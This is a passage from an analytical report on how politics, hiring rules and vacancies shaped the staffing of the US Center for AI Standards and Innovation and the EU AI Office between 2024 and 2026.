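One explanation for these troubles is that the first appointments tied the institute to effective altruism and the AI safety movement, so Trump's officials distrusted it when they took over. Some Republicans certainly saw Biden's AI policy as tied to these movements. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about AI specialists on loan from outside organisations. He suggested that these specialists were shaping policy to benefit the organisations' funders, and named Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy.

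The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a White House adviser, recruited Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

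The article appeared on 17 April 2026, about a week before Burns lost his post, so the idea of a hidden link between Anthropic and the government's AI staff was already circulating. There is no sign that it influenced the decision. Matheny also left the White House in June 2022, more than a year before the institute existed. Anyone who already believed this story would probably have distrusted a Biden AI institute even if Christiano had never joined it.

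This explanation fits badly with what happened to individuals. If the first appointments had tainted the unit, Christiano should have been among the first to go, because the press had named him as an effective altruist and a doomer, but he worked under Trump for well over a year. Trump's Commerce Department then chose Burns, another researcher from the leading AI companies, to run the unit. Budd's praise for the staff is further evidence that not all Republicans saw them as aligned with the Democrats.

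Christiano's post was less visible than a director's, which may have protected him. The British case is harder to dismiss, because the UK's AISI recruited from the same circles and had Christiano on its advisory board, yet prime ministers from both main parties supported it.

Reputation through association did matter, but in a narrower way. Burns seems to have lost the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a public fight with the administration. His OpenAI background apparently bothered nobody. The objection to Anthropic may not have lasted, since Gold reported in August that Trump no longer regarded the company as a threat to national security. A director with the same work history might have kept the job a year earlier or later.

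### Would a new administration have remade it anyway?

The other explanation is that Trump's administration would have changed the institute regardless of who worked there. Kelly's departure supports this. She came from Biden's White House and had helped write the order that created her job, and people in that position seldom stay long under a president of the other party. The planned dismissals also support it, because cuts to probationary staff hit a new unit hardest, whatever its members believe.

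Other agencies fared as badly or worse. The cybersecurity agency that Trump's June order put in charge of part of the testing had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The agency had no particular connection with effective altruism, but Trump had already quarrelled with it over the 2020 election, so it is not a neutral comparison.

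The second renaming clearly had little to do with the unit's staff. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and other parts of the government adopted it at about the same time. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is a general page about the agency's AI work, last updated on 30 September 2026. The National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* uses the term for research the agency funds. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the president announced the force in October.

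Fall's tenure is probably the best test of the two explanations. He had served in Trump's first administration, and no report linked him to Anthropic or effective altruism. If the unit's problem had been its association with people the administration distrusted, his arrival should have helped. But within weeks of his appointment, the White House deleted CAISI's announcement and halted its reports, and he was gone by late July. David Sacks, Trump's own AI adviser, had left his post in March without a named successor, so the instability was not confined to people the administration distrusted.

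But the change of president doesn't explain the timing well. In 2025 the new administration renamed the unit and added a task, but didn't change most of its testing. The most severe interventions came between April and June 2026, about 15 to 17 months after Trump took office.

By then the technology had changed. In April Anthropic declared its Mythos model too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Testing such models became a matter of national security, and more powerful agencies wanted to control it. Gold's sources describe officials arguing over whether to send the work to the NSA, move CAISI to another department or bring it into the White House. CAISI had 30 people and no legal powers, so it was poorly placed to win that argument, regardless of its reputation.

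The change of president therefore explains the events of 2025 fairly well, and the struggle over powerful models explains much of what happened in 2026. The first appointments explain little of either, but they may have had more influence on what stayed the same. Christiano joined in 2024 to lead national security testing, and the unit still focused on it in 2026, under a different president and another name. This could be a founder effect, but Lutnick had also ordered the unit to keep working on security, and Christiano was there for most of the period.

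A law would protect the unit better than a good reputation has. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would make CAISI permanent and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. The bill's supporters hope that stability would also help CAISI attract staff. A more ambitious draft bill would authorise $100 million.

### Recruiting after the removals

Someone who takes a government post usually bears most of the cost at the start, by leaving a job, giving up shares or moving house, and gets the benefit gradually. Suppose these costs are worth two years of the benefit, and a candidate expects to stay three years unless the White House removes them almost immediately. If *p* is the chance of that removal, the expected stay is 3(1 − *p*) years, and the job is worth taking only if

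$$3(1-p) > 2$$

So *p* must be below one in three. The numbers are invented to show how a risk that once seemed negligible could be decisive after a removal like Burns's.

A former Anthropic researcher would reasonably fear this risk more than a former energy official would. Hogarth could remove a conflict of interest by selling his shares, but recruits cannot change where they used to work. If they believe that having worked at Anthropic disqualifies them, CAISI will lose access to many of the few people who have worked on the most advanced models. The favoured employers could also change again with the next political dispute.

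Gold quotes an AI policy expert close to the administration's discussions who said that "you have to be a missionary to do this job". The expert thought the next director would need technical skill, political sense and a big enough name to attract other specialists. Burns might have had the technical skill and the name. A candidate who meets all three requirements will usually have other offers and a long public record that someone can object to.

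There are no published figures on applications or refused offers, so the damage is hard to measure. The search for a director may have been long because candidates turned the job down, or because officials couldn't agree on anyone. The Associated Press reports that the unit has lost staff but doesn't give a number. Ordinary researchers may care less about who the director is than about whether they can test unreleased models. For them, the ban on publishing could be the greater deterrent, because it would leave them with little to show their next employer.

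## The EU AI Office: key scientific posts left empty

Unlike its British and American counterparts, the European Union's AI Office can legally compel AI companies to cooperate. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, including extra duties for companies that make the most advanced ones. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also has units for robotics, health research and helping businesses adopt AI (European Commission, *European AI Office*).

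The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and follows its staff rules. It opened in June 2024 without a lead scientific adviser or a head for its AI Safety unit, the posts most concerned with how to test advanced models. The unit got a head after 18 months, but the adviser's post stayed empty for more than two years.

### Priority for officials

Three members of the European Parliament, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, asked in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* (2024) how the Commission would choose the office's director. They wanted an international expert with a proven record. The Commission chose Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997 who already ran its AI directorate. Kroet's *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* (2024) describes the new office as a restructuring of an existing unit. Kilian Gross, the new head of regulation,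 had also worked on AI policy in the same department, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024).

The preference for insiders is partly a legal requirement. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), an advert for a team leader in the AI Office, says existing officials and people who have passed an EU recruitment competition have priority. The Commission can give the post to someone else only if none of them is the best fit.

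Outsiders also start on lower grades. The team leader needed at least five years of legal experience, four of them leading or coordinating a team. The advert gave a range from grade AD5 to AD12, but the higher grades were in practice for officials. An outsider would normally start between AD5 and AD7, and could start at AD8 only in "very exceptional circumstances".

Outsiders get fixed-term contracts, whose length depends on the type of post.

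| Post | First contract | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader (temporary agent) | 1 to 3 years | 5 years |
| Lead scientific adviser (temporary agent) | 4 years | 6 years |
| Technology specialist, lawyer, operations specialist or paralegal (contract agent, 2026 call) | 1 year | 6 years |

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes how contract agents apply. Candidates register in an EU-wide database and also fill in a form for the AI Office. When a post becomes vacant, staff search the forms for the most suitable candidates, who may then have to take a multiple-choice test and attend an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee a job. The call, for about 40 posts during 2027, closed on 8 September 2026, so even the first recruits would probably wait almost four months after the deadline to start, and the last might wait more than a year.

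Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, reports that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Its source is Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and donates to Transformer's publisher. One-year contracts should allow the office to hire faster because, in the earlier example, a bad hire who stays a year justifies only about seven weeks of extra searching.

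The office's recent adverts offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. The top of that range is about 60% of the maximum salary for most staff at Britain's AISI. The office also normally hires only EU citizens, while AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. A staffing expert told Transformer that there was probably also an unwritten political wish for a mix of nationalities. The team leader advert encouraged applicants from 15 underrepresented countries but reserved no posts for them.

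### The search for a lead scientific adviser

The adviser was to lead the office's scientific work on general-purpose models, especially on how to test them. In June 2024 an internal source told Agence Europe not to expect a name before the summer.

The Commission first announced that it would recruit the adviser externally. On 3 September, *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the Commission was instead looking for an official inside the EU institutions. It found nobody suitable. On 25 October, *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that outsiders could now apply, and mentioned earlier "internal political dynamics" around the post. Applications opened on 15 November and closed on 13 December, according to *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission,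 2024).

The post of lead scientific advisor was still empty in May 2025 despite dozens of applications, Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The Commission announced an appointment about 19 months after applications closed, as enforcement of the AI Act began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the advisor.

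Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had argued against the internal search while it was under way, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They expected the adviser to strongly influence later hiring, and thought the office would struggle to attract the other specialists it needed without a well-qualified scientist in the post. They also doubted that any EU official had the right background.

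They were right about the officials, since the Commission looked and found no one. Their evidence that a famous first hire attracts others is weaker. They cite the 50 years of experience that the British taskforce gathered in less than three months, and the American institute's appointment of Paul Christiano "in a similar timeline". But the US Department of Commerce announced Christiano's appointment more than five months after announcing the institute. Neither example shows how many people applied because of who was already there.

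The Commission had some good reasons for its procedure. Giving officials priority is a general rule. An official could probably also have started sooner, and would have known how to get decisions through the Commission. Oliver Ilott's knowledge of Whitehall was similarly valuable to AISI.

The Commission also had a recent reason to be careful about nationality. In 2023 it appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist, a post that would have given her a say in fines on American technology companies. She withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president. The Commission said then that its rules allow some exceptions for people from outside the EU, but it required the AI adviser to be an EU citizen.

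The internal search can't explain most of the delay. It added at most five months, from the office's opening in June to the advert in November. After the deadline, the Commission still had to shortlist and interview candidates and check for conflicts of interest, and the winner had to be eligible for security clearance. These steps should not take 19 months. A preferred candidate may have turned the job down, or the Commission may have rejected everyone and started again, but there is no clear public explanation.

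The conditions of the job probably excluded some strong candidates. The European Commission's vacancy notice (*Objava slobodnog radnog mjesta glavnog znanstvenog savjetnika*, 2024, Croatian version) required 15 years of work experience after a first degree, and a doctorate could count for at most three of them. Someone who graduated in 2012 was therefore ineligible, however important their work on language models. Experience of evaluating AI or building large advanced systems was an advantage but not a requirement.

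Pay is a less convincing explanation. *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) estimates the basic salary at €13,500 to €15,000 a month, or €162,000 to €180,000 a year. That is roughly what AISI pays its best-paid staff below senior leadership. AI companies offer far more, but AISI faced the same competition and had its first research directors within months.

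Abate is an outsider, as Petropoulos and Reddel wanted, but he comes from a university instead of an AI company. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* gives his field as the verification and control of systems that behave partly at random. Verification means showing, often mathematically, that a system will do what its designers specified. That training is useful for judging companies' safety claims, though testing a chatbot for dangerous abilities is a rather different skill.

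He also arrived too late to choose the first team. The AI Safety unit already had nearly 40 people, and the Commission had written the job descriptions for the 2027 posts before announcing his name. He could still influence who gets those posts.

### The AI Safety unit's first staff

The unit began hiring long before it had a head. Its first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. According to Transformer, the Commission also recruited 27 technology specialists for the AI Office as a whole in two hiring rounds in 2024. At least two people left the office for AISI in 2025.

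In December 2025 the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse as the unit's first head. He has two decades of experience in digital policy, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). When he was chosen, the unit already had specialists from a leading university and an AI company.

By June 2026 it had more than 40 staff. In a reply to a member of parliament, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Petropoulos and Reddel's prediction was therefore too pessimistic, at least about numbers. But a background in cybersecurity doesn't necessarily mean experience with the most advanced AI models, and the Commission hasn't given a figure for such experience comparable to the British one.

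Brauner and his colleagues were junior in rank but not in expertise, so they could probably do much of an absent adviser's technical work, such as designing tests and reading companies' safety reports. They would have found it harder to settle a dispute with another department or promise a candidate a job, because they lacked the authority. Sioli or another manager presumably covered for the missing head on top of their existing work.

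The long vacancy also makes it unclear who set the unit's hiring standard. Delescluse can't have set it for the people who joined before him. Officials in the directorate probably made the formal decisions, and the first specialists may have helped them judge technical skill. If so, Brauner and the others had more influence over later hiring than their rank suggests, but there is no public account of who sat on the interview panels.

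### How many people work there

Published headcounts for the office range from 100 to 145, mostly because they come from different dates. Some reports have also mixed up staff in post with staff the Commission hoped to hire.

| Date | Staff in post | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Not yet open | 100 |
| May 2024 | About 60 | 140 |
| May 2025 | 100 | 140 by the end of 2025 |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | About 160 by the end of 2025 |
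| July 2026 | 145 | 38 more, if the 2027 budget allows |

The planned staff of the office grew from 100 to 140, but the extra 40 were people who already worked for the Commission. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission first meant to transfer 20 people from within and recruit 80 from elsewhere. In May, Kroet put the total at 140, of whom about 80 still had to be recruited. The Commission had told national governments not to expect extra money for the office in the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027.

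The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). That was 15 fewer than it had hoped to have seven months earlier.

Only about half of the 145 staff work on the AI Act's rules. An official told Soares that the regulation and compliance unit had 34 staff and the AI Safety unit 38. Stan gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the two units together. A few people arriving or leaving could explain these differences. Axel Voss, one of the MEPs who had asked about the director, argued in December 2024 that the two units needed at least 200 staff.

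The further 38 posts were only a proposal when enforcement began. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the office was "now expanding" by that number, which could suggest that the new staff were already in place. The call for about 40 contract agents is probably for much the same posts, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the call.

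### Did the vacancies do lasting harm?

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the office sent companies its first formal requests for information. It also asked companies whose models might pose large-scale risks about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had "done its homework".

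That is some evidence that able staff made up for the missing leaders, but it isn't strong, because sending questions is easier than judging the answers. An overworked team might have missed a weak safety test that an experienced scientist would have noticed, and outsiders could not tell if this had happened.

If the vacancies did lasting harm, it was most likely to the code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. The Commission appointed 13 outside experts to write it in September 2024, and about 1,000 people took part. The code missed its deadline of 2 May 2025. An official told Kroet that participants had asked for longer consultations, so the vacancies may not have caused the delay. By mid-September, 27 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

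The 13 experts wrote the code while both scientific posts were empty, and it could influence how the office judges models long after its first staff have left. An adviser in place by the summer of 2024 could have argued for stricter or more practical tests. But the experts were there to supply the knowledge an adviser would have brought, and companies and governments would have pressed for changes whoever held the post.

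Since June 2026 a scientific panel of 60 outside experts has also advised the office. Its members include people who could not ordinarily work for the European Commission, such as Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel in October to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models. Abate was appointed to the panel, which may be how the Commission came to consider him. The panel reduces the office's dependence on any one adviser, but its members have other jobs and can't run the office's tests from day to day.

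The office also depends less than AISI on its staff's reputation to get companies to cooperate. AISI relies on companies' goodwill, but Virkkunen pointed out that from August 2026 companies would have to answer the AI Office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to models. A well-known adviser might still help the office recruit.

The AI Office's reputation for being willing to use these powers is still forming. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office's actions in its first six months of enforcement will probably influence its approach for years. SaferAI had signed a letter urging the Commission to act firmly, so it had a reason to stress the importance of this early period. If Touzet is right, the staff in post in late 2026, including Abate, may influence the office more than the few who arrived in 2024.

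### A first team that has to leave

Contract agents can stay for at most six years. Specialists who joined in late 2024 on the same terms as the 2026 call would therefore have to leave those posts by late 2030. Moving to a temporary agent's contract would give them at most one more year, because non-permanent staff can work for the Commission for no more than seven years in any twelve.

If all 27 of the first technology specialists joined at the same time and 15% of those remaining left each year, about ten would still be there after six years. About five would remain after ten years if they had permanent contracts, but none would under the six-year limit. The limit would also make the last ten leave at almost the same time, which is the most damaging way for a unit to lose them according to Bryant's model.

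This limits the first team's direct influence, but it doesn't rule out a founder effect. Anyone who joins in early 2027 would overlap with the first specialists for more than three years, long enough to learn how they test models. The newcomers could then pass those habits on until their own contracts end in 2033. The Future of Humanity Institute also replaced most of its researchers every few years, yet it kept its early habits for much longer. However, it had Nick Bostrom throughout. The AI Office has no permanent specialist in an equivalent position, and even Abate can stay only until about 2032.

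Only officials can stay, so the office's lasting habits are more likely to come from the Commission than from Oxford, Google or AISI. Even so, any individual official may move to another department.

A specialist can avoid the time limit by passing a competition and becoming an official. This would keep some knowledge in the office, but the specialists who stay would probably not be representative of the whole group. Those who try will tend to be the ones who like working for the Commission, and the competition may not reward skill at testing AI models. As in Schneider's model, the remaining technical staff could gradually come to resemble the rest of the institution.
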